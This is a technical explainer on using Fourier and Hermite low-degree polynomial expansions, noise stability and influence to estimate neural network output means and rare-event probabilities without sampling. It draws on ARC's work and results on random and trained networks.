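# Fourier and low-degree polynomial methods for predicting neural network output statistics

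## What is being estimated, and the polynomial expansions used to estimate it

Fourier and low-degree polynomial methods predict a neural network's average output from a polynomial that describes the network, rather than from many trial runs. Each term is a constant multiplied by a product of input variables, and a term is low-degree when that product has few factors. The methods draw on the Fourier analysis of functions on bits and, for Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, on Hermite polynomials. They predict well when a few low-degree terms determine the average, and poorly when it depends on many variables acting together.

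Most people estimate such an average by running the network on random inputs. Interest in estimating it without running the network comes largely from AI safety, because some of the most worrying outputs are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Much of the recent work is by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to deduce a network's behavior from its weights.

### The estimation task

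The estimator receives the network's weights and a formally specified distribution over its inputs. It has to return the average, over that distribution, of some function of the output. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pose the problem for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain kind of network that alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and passing each resulting number through a nonlinear "activation" function φ. With two hidden layers it looks like this:

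M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x))

Here x is a list of n numbers, each W is an n-by-n matrix, and φ is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the goal is to estimate E[M(X)], the expected output. ARC has also opened this problem to the public as a contest, starting with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers. Contestants may use any method that stays within a limit on computation.

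A method that estimates means can also be used to estimate other statistics. The variance is the mean of the squared output minus the square of the mean. The probability that an output exceeds a threshold is the mean of a step function that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Wu and colleagues estimate tail probabilities by replacing the last activation function with such a step function. A loss function that depends only on the output can also replace the last activation function.

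For language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the target as the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property. Wu and Hilton test the simple property that a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) gets the highest score in the vocabulary. In the application ARC has in mind, the property would be whether a detector flags the output as catastrophic.

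### Averaging over inputs, not over weights

Much of deep learning theory instead fixes the input and averages over random weights, as they are before training. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves that fully connected networks with random weights converge to Gaussian processes as their hidden layers widen, with the depth and the input and output dimensions held fixed. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) explains the mechanism for one hidden layer. The number entering each hidden unit is Gaussian at any width. The activation function makes it non-Gaussian, but the network's output is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian by the central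 limit theorem.

Results of this kind describe the population of networks that a random initialization could produce, and they help little with one particular network. For example, if the last layer's weights are independent with mean zero, the output averaged over the weights is 0 at every input. The quantity to be estimated here is a single network's output averaged over inputs, which is generally not 0 and changes from one draw of the weights to the next.

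Physicists call the average for a fixed network "quenched" and the average over random weights "annealed". Wu and colleagues average over weights only to evaluate the method, by measuring its squared error on each network and then taking the mean over many networks.

### The sampling baseline

Monte Carlo sampling draws N random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error is the variance of the network's output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. This holds for any network whose output has finite variance, whatever its internal structure, which makes sampling hard to replace.

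Wu and colleagues measure mean squared error in units of the variance of a single run, so sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N. One run through a network of width n and fixed depth takes on the order of n² arithmetic operations, so sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach an error of ε² in these units.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If an event has probability p, the estimate from N samples has mean squared error p(1−p)/N, while always guessing zero has squared error p². Guessing zero is therefore more accurate once p falls below roughly 1/N. At that point the samples usually contain no example of the event and, as Wu and Hilton point out, cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

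Harmful outputs can matter even at very low probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and note that events this rare are almost certain to occur eventually when a model is used at large scale. An attacker can also search for the rare inputs that cause them.

Knowing a network's structure can sometimes help avoid the problem. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a stylized example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the joint probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

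ARC looks for mechanistic estimates, which are derived from a network's weights and structure without sampling any outputs. It conjectures that these estimates can always do as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Polynomial expansions are among the main tools for computing mechanistic estimates.

### The Fourier expansion on bits

Take a function f of n bits, and write each bit as +1 or −1. For any subset S of the bits, let xˢ stand for the product of the bits in S. This product is the parity of S, and it changes sign whenever any one of its bits flips. For the empty set the product is 1 by convention. O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the standard textbook, proves that every real-valued f has exactly one expression of the form

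f(x) = Σ f̂(S) xˢ, summed over all subsets S.

This is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. To show that an expansion exists, we take a point a and multiply the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over every bit i. The product equals 1 at a and 0 at every other point. Multiplying it by f(a) and summing over all a gives a polynomial that agrees with f everywhere. No variable needs to be squared, because xᵢ² = 1. The expansion is unique because the 2ⁿ parities span a space of 2ⁿ dimensions.

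The degree of a term is the number of bits in its product, and the degree of f is the largest degree among the terms with nonzero coefficients. The weight of f at degree k is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S of size k. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) applies the same expansion and notion of degree to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

Computer scientists also use a second notion of degree, based on arithmetic modulo 2. Parity is a sum of bits in that arithmetic, so it has degree one however many bits it involves. In the Fourier sense, which is the one that matters for averages, the parity of 20 bits has degree 20. O'Donnell (2012) compares the two notions in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes with the same title as the book.

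Suppose now that the bits are independent and uniform, so that each has mean 0. Multiply two parities, xˢ and xᵀ. Any bit in both sets appears squared and drops out, which leaves the product of the bits that lie in exactly one of the two sets. The mean of that product is the product of the individual means. It is therefore 0 unless no bits are left, which happens only when S and T are the same set. So if we multiply the expansion of f by xˢ and average, every term vanishes except one:

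f̂(S) = E[f(x) xˢ]

Taking S to be the empty set shows that the mean E[f] equals f̂(∅). Averaging f² in the same way removes all the cross terms and leaves E[f²] = Σ f̂(S)². Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, which is the sum of f̂(S)² over all nonempty S, or equivalently the total weight at degrees one and above. When f takes only the values +1 and −1, f² is always 1, so the weights over all degrees add up to 1.

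The same calculation gives the error from truncation, which means keeping the terms up to some degree k and dropping the rest. The mean squared difference between f and its truncation equals the weight above degree k, and no other polynomial of degree k or less comes closer to f. Truncation is useful because it leaves far fewer terms. A function of 256 bits has 2²⁵⁶ coefficients, too many to list, but only 32,897 of them have degree two or less, and about 2.8 million have degree three or less.

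### The Hermite expansion for Gaussian inputs

The MLPs in ARC's work take Gaussian inputs, and there Hermite polynomials play the part of the parities. O'Donnell constructs them by starting from the powers 1, z, z², z³ and so on, removing from each the part that overlaps with the earlier ones under the Gaussian distribution, and rescaling so that each has a mean square of 1. The first four are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

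For several independent inputs, the basis consists of products such as h₂(z₁)h₁(z₃). The degree of a product is the sum of the subscripts on h, which is three in this example. Any function with a finite mean square has a unique expansion in these products. As with one input, each coefficient is the average of the function times its basis polynomial. The mean is still the coefficient on the constant 1, and the variance is still the sum of the squares of all the other coefficients.

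The one real difference from the case of bits is that a Gaussian variable can appear to any power, so even a function of a single variable usually has infinitely many terms, and a high-degree term need not involve an interaction between variables. ReLU is an example, with mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and variance about 0.341 under a standard Gaussian. The degree-one term supplies 73% of that variance, the degree-two term 23%, and all the higher degrees together the remaining 3%.

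Authors scale the polynomials differently, so their coefficients are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues omit the rescaling that O'Donnell uses and instead put a factor of 1/k! in front of each degree-k term. ReLU's degree-two coefficient is 0.399 in their convention and 0.282 in O'Donnell's. Wu and colleagues also center and scale the polynomials to match the mean and variance of the activation function's Gaussian input.

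### How higher-degree terms get into the mean

Under the distribution that defines the basis, a function's mean is its degree-zero term, so truncating the function's expansion does not change the mean. Higher-degree terms still matter for estimating a whole network's mean, because the network's degree-zero coefficient is the average over all inputs, which is not known in advance. An estimator that works from the weights has to build this coefficient from simpler functions inside the network, and higher-degree terms produce constants as those functions are combined.

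Two functions of three bits show how this happens. The first is the majority function, which returns whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often:

majority = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2

Its weight is 3/4 at degree one and 1/4 at degree three. (O'Donnell's lecture notes mistakenly give 1/2 for each; the three degree-one coefficients are each 1/2, so their squares sum to 3/4.) The other function is the parity x₁x₂x₃, which has all its weight at degree three. Under uniform inputs, both functions have mean 0 and variance 1, and dropping all terms above degree one still gives the correct mean for both.

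If the next layer of a network applies a ReLU to each function, the true mean afterwards is 0.5 in both cases, because each function is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Keeping only the degree-one part of majority gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2, whose mean after the ReLU is 0.375. Parity has no terms below degree three, so its truncation is the zero function and the estimate is 0.

Squaring, the simplest nonlinearity, multiplies every term of a polynomial by itself and by every other term. Any parity times itself is 1, so each coefficient f̂(S) adds f̂(S)² to the new constant term. This is why methods that work through a network layer by layer track cumulants such as covariances, which summarize joint variation, as well as means.

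Multiplying by another function has a similar effect. O'Donnell gives the general formula, Plancherel's theorem, in which the mean of f times g is the sum of f̂(S)ĝ(S) over all S. Majority and parity on three bits share only the degree-three term, with coefficients −1/2 and 1, so their product has mean −0.5, whereas the degree-one parts alone would give 0. Products like this come up when checking whether several conditions hold at once.

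Changing the input distribution also amounts to multiplying f by another function. Let φ(x) now be the probability of x under the new distribution divided by its probability under the uniform one. The mean of f under the new distribution is then the mean of φf under the uniform distribution. If the bits stay independent but bit i has mean μᵢ, φ is the product of the factors (1 + μᵢxᵢ), and its coefficient on each set S is the product of the μᵢ for i in S. By Plancherel's theorem, the new mean is the polynomial for f evaluated with each xᵢ replaced by μᵢ.

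Suppose each bit has mean 0.5, so that it is +1 three times out of four. Majority then averages 0.75 − 0.0625 = 0.6875, and parity averages 0.5³ = 0.125. The degree-one part of majority gives 0.75, which is a fair approximation. For parity, every truncation below degree three gives 0. The same calculation for other biases looks like this:

| Mean of each bit | Majority, exact | Majority, degree-one part only | Parity, exact | Parity, truncated below degree three |
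|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1495 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9855 | 1.35 | 0.729 | 0 |

When the input bits are independent and each has mean μ, the expected value of a degree-k term is its coefficient times μᵏ. High-degree terms therefore contribute little when μ is near 0, where the distribution is close to uniform, but they matter when the bits are strongly biased. For example, at μ = 0.9 the degree-one part of three-bit majority has mean 1.35, although the function itself never exceeds 1.

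The old coefficients also no longer give the variance directly. For majority at a bias of 0.5, the variance is 1 − 0.6875², or about 0.53, although the squared coefficients still add up to 1. One can build a new basis for the biased bits in which the mean is again the degree-zero term, but this requires recomputing all the coefficients.

Correlations between bits can change a function's mean much more than a small bias in each bit. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from the four whose three bits multiply to +1, so that φ is 1 + x₁x₂x₃. Each bit still has mean 0 and each pair of bits is still independent, so this distribution looks the same as the original if we examine only one or two bits at a time. But the mean of parity rises from 0 to 1, and the mean of majority falls from 0 to −0.5. Majority has three quarters of its weight at degree one, but its degree-one part still has mean 0,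 so the whole change comes from its degree-three term.

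## Measuring how much of a network's behavior is low-degree

Before truncating a network's expansion, we need to know how much weight lies above the cutoff degree. Computing every coefficient is infeasible for 256 inputs, but two averages over runs of the network provide most of this information. One measures how stable the output is under random noise in the whole input, and the other how much the output changes when a single input flips. Both require a basis that is orthogonal under the distribution of the inputs actually used.

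### Choosing a basis that fits the inputs

The Hermite product construction works for any independent inputs if, for each input, we use polynomials that are orthogonal under its distribution. For a ±1 bit with mean μ, the only polynomial needed besides the constant is (x − μ)/√(1 − μ²), which has mean 0 and variance 1.

A function's degree profile depends on the input distribution, because changing the distribution changes the basis and moves weight between degrees. For example, three-bit majority has no degree-two term under uniform ±1 bits. If each bit has mean 0.5, 60% of the function's variance is at degree one, 20% at degree two and 20% at degree three.

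Correlated Gaussian inputs are easy to handle, because a linear change of variables makes them independent without changing a polynomial's degree. Real data are harder because neighboring pixels and words depend on each other in ways that no linear change removes, so products of single-input polynomials are no longer orthogonal. The degree of a term can also become ambiguous. For example, on the four inputs whose three ±1 bits multiply to +1, x₁x₂ always equals x₃, so the same function can be written with degree two or degree one. On these inputs, majority loses its degree-three term and becomes (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2.

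For dependent inputs, one can still define the weight up to degree k as the mean square of the best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most k. But building the basis requires the averages of products of up to 2k inputs, and the coefficient on each term depends on the order in which terms are added to the basis. The simple formulas for noise and influence given below also do not hold.

A common workaround is to choose an artificial distribution with independent inputs. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) hide random subsets of the words in a prompt and treat each word's presence or absence as a bit, which makes the parities exactly orthogonal. They report that an earlier method failed in practice because its non-orthogonal basis amplified noise. But the results describe the model's behavior on masked text, most of which nobody would write.

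The choice between bits and Gaussians often matters less. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2005) prove an invariance principle in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. If no single input has much influence on a low-degree polynomial, its values have nearly the same distribution under both kinds of input.

### Noise stability

The noise stability of f at ρ is the average of f(x)f(y), where x is a random input and y is a noisy copy of x. For binary inputs, each bit of y is copied from x with probability ρ and redrawn otherwise, so it has correlation ρ with the matching bit of x. For Gaussian inputs, y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²)z, where z is an independent Gaussian input.

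To see what this measures, expand both factors. The average of xˢyᵀ is 0 unless S and T are the same set, and when they are, each bit in the set contributes a factor of ρ. Writing Wᵏ for the weight at degree k, we get

Stab_ρ(f) = W⁰ + ρW¹ + ρ²W² + ρ³W³ + …

At ρ = 0.9, a single bit has stability 0.9, the majority function on many bits has about 0.71, and the parity of 20 bits has 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. O'Donnell derives the formula for majority, 1 − (2/π)arccos ρ, from the central limit theorem.

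Estimating noise stability takes two runs of the network per pair of inputs. If the output is always +1 or −1, the standard error from M pairs is at most 1/√M, so 10,000 pairs give a standard error of at most 0.01, regardless of the input dimension.

The stability gives an upper bound on the high-degree weight. If it is 1 − δ times the mean square of f, then terms of degree T or more hold at most δ/(1 − ρᵀ) of the mean square, because each loses at least a fraction 1 − ρᵀ of its weight to the noise. (A lemma in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* uses the same argument, but a sign error in its formula for T makes the required degree negative.) For the majority function on many inputs at ρ = 0.9, the bound on the weight at degree 21 and above is 0.32, while the actual weight is about 0.11.

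Subtracting the mean first is important. A detector that outputs +1 on one input in a thousand and −1 otherwise has a mean of −0.998, so the constant term alone gives it a stability of at least 0.996 for every positive ρ, even if its pattern of detections is complicated. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the variance leaves only degrees one and above.

The 0-or-1 indicator of a rare event is mostly high-degree. O'Donnell's notes include a theorem on small sets that applies to any event with probability α under uniform bits. If the event occurs at x, it also occurs at the noisy copy with probability at most α raised to the power (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For a one-in-a-million event, this bound is 48% at ρ = 0.9 and only 1% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.1, the theorem and the formula for noise stability together imply that terms of degree two or less hold at most about 0.12% of the indicator's mean square,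 so a quadratic approximation misses nearly all of it. The score that a detector compares with its threshold may still be low-degree, so it can make sense to approximate the score and handle the threshold separately.

### Total influence

The influence of input i is the mean square of half the change in f when bit i flips. For outputs of ±1 it is the probability that the flip changes the output. O'Donnell shows that it equals the sum of the squared coefficients on all sets containing i. Adding up over inputs counts a set of size k exactly k times, so the total influence is

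I(f) = W¹ + 2W² + 3W³ + …

Dividing I by the variance gives the average degree of the function's variation. Each unit of weight above degree k adds at least k to I, so the total weight above degree k is at most I/k.

Total influence can be estimated by flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input, squaring half the change in output, averaging over many trials and multiplying by the number of input bits, n. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, call this quantity average sensitivity and give its value as n for parity, on the order of √n for majority, 1 for a function that returns its first bit, and 1/n for the mean of the bits. The value for the mean is small only because its variance is also 1/n. Dividing total influence by variance gives the mean an average degree of 1, the same as for a single bit.

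Total influence is also the slope of noise stability at ρ = 1, where there is no noise. A little weight at very high degrees can dominate total influence. The majority function on 10,001 bits has total influence of about 80, which implies only that at most 79% of the weight lies at degree 101 and above. Noise stability at ρ = 0.99 lowers that bound to about 14%, and the true share is about 5%. For smooth functions of Gaussian inputs, the mean squared length of the gradient replaces total influence. For a hard threshold, the corresponding sum of degree times weight is infinite.

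The Majority Is Stablest theorem, covered in O'Donnell's notes, implies that a balanced ±1 function can be noticeably more stable than majority only if at least one input has substantial influence. So if a classifier outputs +1 half the time and has a stability of 0.8 at ρ = 0.9, at least one of its inputs must have substantial influence.

### Why noise stability does not reveal the whole spectrum

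Noise stability is a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are the weights Wᵏ, so its exact values at enough settings of ρ would determine every weight. But solving for the weights from sampled values is ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny measurement errors cause large errors in the weights.

Measuring noise stability at a few values of ρ works well for bounding the total weight above some degree, but poorly for locating that weight. For example, a function with all its weight at degree 20 and one with half at degree 18 and half at degree 22 have noise stabilities that differ by at most 0.0027 at any ρ between −1 and 1. For a ±1 output, reducing the standard error to that size takes about 136,000 pairs of inputs. If the first function instead has weights of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 at degrees 16, 20 and 24, the largest difference falls to 0.00006 and the number of pairs rises to about 280 million. Finding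 the individual large coefficients requires a different design of queries.

### Functions with guaranteed low-degree weight

For some classes of function, theorems limit the high-degree weight without any measurement. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, study circuits of AND and OR gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. If a circuit has M gates in d layers and its input bits are independent and uniform, its weight above degree t is at most

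2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

Their proof fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. By Håstad's switching lemma, the bottom two layers of the simplified circuit can usually switch from an AND of small ORs to an OR of small ANDs, or the reverse. The upper of these two layers then has the same type of gate as the layer above it, so the two merge and the circuit loses a layer. Repeating these steps leaves a low-degree function with high probability. This would be unlikely if the original circuit had much weight at high degrees, because some of its high-degree terms would still involve many free bits.

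The theorem is mainly useful for describing growth rates. For a two-layer circuit of 1,000 gates, it guarantees that less than 1% of the weight lies above a given degree only when that degree is at least about 124,000. *Criticality of AC^0 formulae* (2022) shows that for formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once, the weight falls exponentially in the degree itself and not just in its d-th root. Furst, Jackson and Smith extend the associated learning method to independent bits with unknown biases.

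Small circuits of fixed depth also have low total influence, at most on the order of (log M)^(d−1) for size M and depth d. But some functions with low influence are not even close to any small circuit of constant depth, according to *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015). Low measured influence therefore shows that a low-degree polynomial will fit well, but it doesn't show how complicated the mechanism is.

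None of this covers neural networks directly, because a single unit with a hard threshold can compute majority, whose influence grows like √n, too fast for a small circuit of constant depth. Peres proves a bound for such units in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*. If the input bits are independent and uniform and each flips with probability ε, the unit's output changes with probability at most 2√ε, regardless of the weights, the threshold or the number of inputs. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had earlier proved a weaker bound, proportional to ε^(1/4), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*.

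Peres divides the bits at random into about 1/ε groups and considers flipping one group at a time. A flip can change the output only if that group's weighted sum is at least as large in magnitude as the sum of everything else, in which case the group's sum has the same sign as the total. The average number of groups whose sums share the total's sign exceeds half by at most about the square root of the number of groups, so only a fraction of about √ε of the groups can change the output when flipped.

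Flipping bits with probability ε corresponds to ρ = 1 − 2ε. Putting ε = 1/(2T) into the earlier limit shows that a threshold unit has at most about 4.5/√T of its weight at degree T and above, which guarantees less than 10% only beyond degree 2,000. Majority has much less weight there, about 0.51/√T, but it declines just as slowly with T. Polynomials approximate kinks much more easily than sudden jumps, and a ReLU of one Gaussian input has about 97% of its variance at degrees one and two.

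*Agnostically learning under permutation invariant distributions* notes that later work extended the results on threshold units to all distributions with independent inputs, and describes dependence between inputs as a significant obstacle. Within a network, this limits the guarantee to the first layer, because units in later layers receive inputs that all depend on the same earlier activations.

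### How depth and activation move the weight in random networks

For deep networks, most exact results concern averages over random weights. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) sampled 10,000 random networks with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units, and converted each output to ±1. With ReLU, more than 10% of the networks computed the same function. The corresponding calculation for infinitely wide networks explains this, because the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the output's mean square.

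Networks with the S-shaped activation erf and large weights showed no such preference, and no function appeared twice. At 32 layers, infinitely wide erf networks without biases approach white noise on the odd degrees, meaning that all odd-degree coefficients have nearly the same average size. Most of the Fourier weight is then at the degrees with the most terms. On seven bits, 55% is at degree three, 33% at degree five and 11% at degree one. A bias toward low degrees is therefore not a general property of neural networks. A weaker version holds for every activation function, in that the average squared coefficient never increases from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next.

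One can follow this effect through the layers by tracking the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. In a very wide network with random weights, the correlation c at one layer determines the correlation at the next. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, scale the weights to keep the mean square constant, leave out biases and write the map as

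C(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + p₃c³ + …

Let pₖ be the share of the activation function's mean square at Hermite degree k. The sum Σₖ pₖρᵏ is then the activation function's noise stability at correlation ρ, divided by its mean square. ReLU has p₀ = 0.318, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.159, which leaves only 0.023 for all higher degrees. Successive ReLU layers raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74, and it tends to 1 as more layers are added.

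Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes its Gaussian mean zero, so p₀ = 0. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the next three layers, and it tends to 0. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation tends to 0 for a nonlinear activation function exactly when the function's mean under a standard Gaussian is zero, provided that neither input is a multiple of the other. The map's coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, so its graph curves upward to the point (1, 1). If p₀ = 0, the graph starts at the origin and stays below the diagonal until that point, so each layer reduces a correlation between 0 and 1. If p₀ is positive, the limit is positive too, although for some activation functions it is less than 1.

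Zero correlation implies independence here because the outputs are nearly Gaussian over the random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that the outputs on any fixed set of inputs become nearly independent as depth grows, which makes these networks candidates for ARC's conjecture about explaining rare properties of random circuits. The result requires the width to grow roughly exponentially with depth, and the derivation assumes that terms of order one over the width squared stay small.

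*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* has a similar recurrence for ReLU, but it converges to about 0.21 instead of 1. This is because it uses the average product of two ReLU outputs as the correlation for the next layer, without first dividing by ReLU's mean square of 1/2.

All these correlations include the mean. Two inputs can have highly correlated outputs simply because the network adds nearly the same constant to both. We can separate out the constant by applying the map once per hidden layer and expanding the result in powers of c. For inputs of high dimension, the coefficient on cᵏ is the expected share of the network's mean square at degree k. Yang and Salman show that uniform bits, standard Gaussians and points on a sphere give almost the same spectrum in this setting. The calculation gives the following figures for wide random networks without biases:

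| Hidden layers | ReLU: constant term's share of mean square | ReLU: degree-one share of variance | ReLU: average degree of variance | Shifted ReLU: degree-one share of variance | Shifted ReLU: average degree of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 73% | 1.5 | 73% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 2.0 | 54% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 68% | 44% | 3.1 | 29% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 83% | 30% | 6.0 | 8% | 21 |

A deep random ReLU network looks simple mainly because it is nearly constant. The remaining variation moves to higher degrees as layers are added, but much more slowly than with the shifted activation. The table doesn't give the value of the constant for a particular network, which depends on the weights drawn.

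### Sensitivity in trained transformers

Training changes the weights, so a trained network may behave quite differently from an untrained one. Hahn and Rofin give a reason to expect low sensitivity in trained transformers. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can represent the parity of its whole input but rarely learns to do so in training. Hahn and Rofin prove that such solutions are brittle. If a transformer is wide enough for its depth and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, a tiny random change to every parameter produces a mean squared change in output of at least about I/(2n) on long inputs, where I is the average sensitivity and n is the input length.

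For parity, I/n is 1 at every input length, so even tiny perturbations change the output substantially once the input is long enough. The bound puts no meaningful constraint on a network computing majority, because I/n shrinks like 1/√n. It also doesn't meaningfully constrain networks computing functions of only a few bits, such as the parity of two or three, which transformers learn well.

The difficulty comes from layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard spread. A transformer can represent parity by using this step to amplify very small differences between inputs, but the amplification must increase with input length if the other parameters stay fixed. Hahn and Rofin note that the brittleness disappears when the model can write intermediate results to a scratchpad, so the argument applies to a single pass through the network. It gives less reason to expect low sensitivity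 from a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

Later measurements on language models mostly agree. Kang and colleagues report that when parts of the input are randomly masked, the important interactions usually involve fewer than five words or other input pieces. They cite Yang and Salman as part of the evidence that such functions are low-degree, but Yang and Salman mainly found that whether they are low-degree depends on the activation function, the weight scale and the depth.

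*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* examines GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens, measuring each token's influence by the average size of the output's gradient. Five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half of it. The first and last tokens had the most influence. The paper compares the count with a limit of 1,024 derived from a general theorem, but this comparison shows little because, for any function, at most ten inputs can each have a tenth or more of the total influence.

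The same work uses both measurements to limit the weight at high degrees, from about 15 upward:

| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from influence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

These figures are percentages in the caption but fractions by definition. They are small either way, and noise stability gives the tighter upper bound for every model. However, they are upper bounds on a share of the mean square, so a large constant term would lower them without making the variation simpler. The theory also assumes independent inputs, but tokens in ordinary text are strongly dependent.

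Training can raise or lower a network's high-degree weight. When a small transformer learned the parity of two or three bits from noisy examples, its noise stability fell toward that of the target function, and the fall began before its accuracy on new examples improved. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, an ordinarily trained model became steadily less stable. Adding a term that rewarded stability to the training objective kept stability high, and the model reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer iterations. Estimating the high-degree weight therefore requires the trained network, since neither its architecture nor its initial state determines that weight.

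## Replacing activation functions and whole layers by polynomials

Measuring a network's high-degree weight shows whether a low-degree polynomial could fit the network, but does not produce the polynomial. To build one from the network's parameters, we can start by replacing the activation functions with polynomials, since every other step in an MLP is linear. It is easy to find a good replacement for a single activation function, but much harder to stack the replacements, because each layer multiplies the degree.

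### The Hermite coefficients of ReLU

In the convention of Wu and colleagues, the Hermite expansion of an activation function φ under a standard Gaussian input Z is

φ(z) = c₀ + c₁He₁(z) + c₂He₂(z)/2! + c₃He₃(z)/3! + …

where He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z and He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The coefficient cₖ is the average of φ(Z)Heₖ(Z). Integrating by parts k times turns this into the average of the k-th derivative of φ, which is often easier to work out.

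For ReLU, c₀ is the mean output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The first derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so c₁ = 0.5. The second derivative is a spike of unit area at zero, so its average is the Gaussian density there, and c₂ is also 0.399. For higher orders, integration by parts moves the remaining derivatives onto the density. The density's slope at zero is 0, so c₃ = 0, and its second derivative there is −0.399, so c₄ = −0.399.

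| Order k | Coefficient cₖ | Part of the mean square, cₖ²/k! | Share of variance up to this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.159 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.080 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 96.7% |
| 4 | −0.399 | 0.007 | 98.6% |

ReLU's mean square is 0.5, and the first three orders supply 97.7% of it. Multiplying them out gives the quadratic

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

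Further progress is slow because of the kink at zero. It takes a degree of about 25 to reach 99.9% of the variance.

### Other inputs and other activation functions

Inside a network, the number entering a unit (its pre-activation) rarely has mean 0 and variance 1. If it is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the k-th term becomes cₖσᵏHeₖ((z − μ)/σ)/k!, and the coefficients change too. Write a for μ/σ, g for the standard Gaussian density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function. Wu and colleagues give formulas for ReLU that reduce to

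c₀ = μΦ(a) + σg(a), c₁ = Φ(a), cₖ = (−1)ᵏ Heₖ₋₂(a) g(a)/σᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 2.

Changing σ alone has no effect on the shares of variance when the mean is 0, because ReLU has the same shape at every scale. Moving the mean has a large effect:

| Mean, in standard deviations | Probability that the unit is on | Variance at degree one | Variance at degrees one and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 94.2% | 98.1% |
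| 0 | 50% | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| −1 | 16% | 36.8% | 79.6% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 34.7% |

The usual figure that a quadratic captures 97% of a ReLU's variance applies only to units whose pre-activations are centered near zero. A unit that is nearly always on is close to linear, while one that is nearly always off resembles the indicator of a rare event, and a quadratic misses about two thirds of its variance.

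The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), defined as zΦ(z), is a smooth function similar to ReLU and is used in GPT-2. For an input with unit variance, its coefficients for degrees zero to four are 0.282, 0.5, 0.423, 0 and −0.353. A degree-two polynomial captures 98.2% of its variance, and a degree-four polynomial captures 99.7%. Because tanh is odd, it has no even-degree terms when its input is centered. A straight line captures 93.0% of its variance, and a cubic captures 98.6%.

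Smoothness matters more at high degrees. In *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022) study the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how very wide networks learn. With one hidden layer and no input bias, the kernel's coefficient at degree k is proportional to (k + 1)cₖ²/k! for k ≥ 1. They prove that these coefficients decay only as k^(−3/2) for ReLU, but at least as fast as exp(−π√(k − 1)/2) for tanh. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) similarly bounds the decay for activation functions with a given number of well-behaved derivatives.

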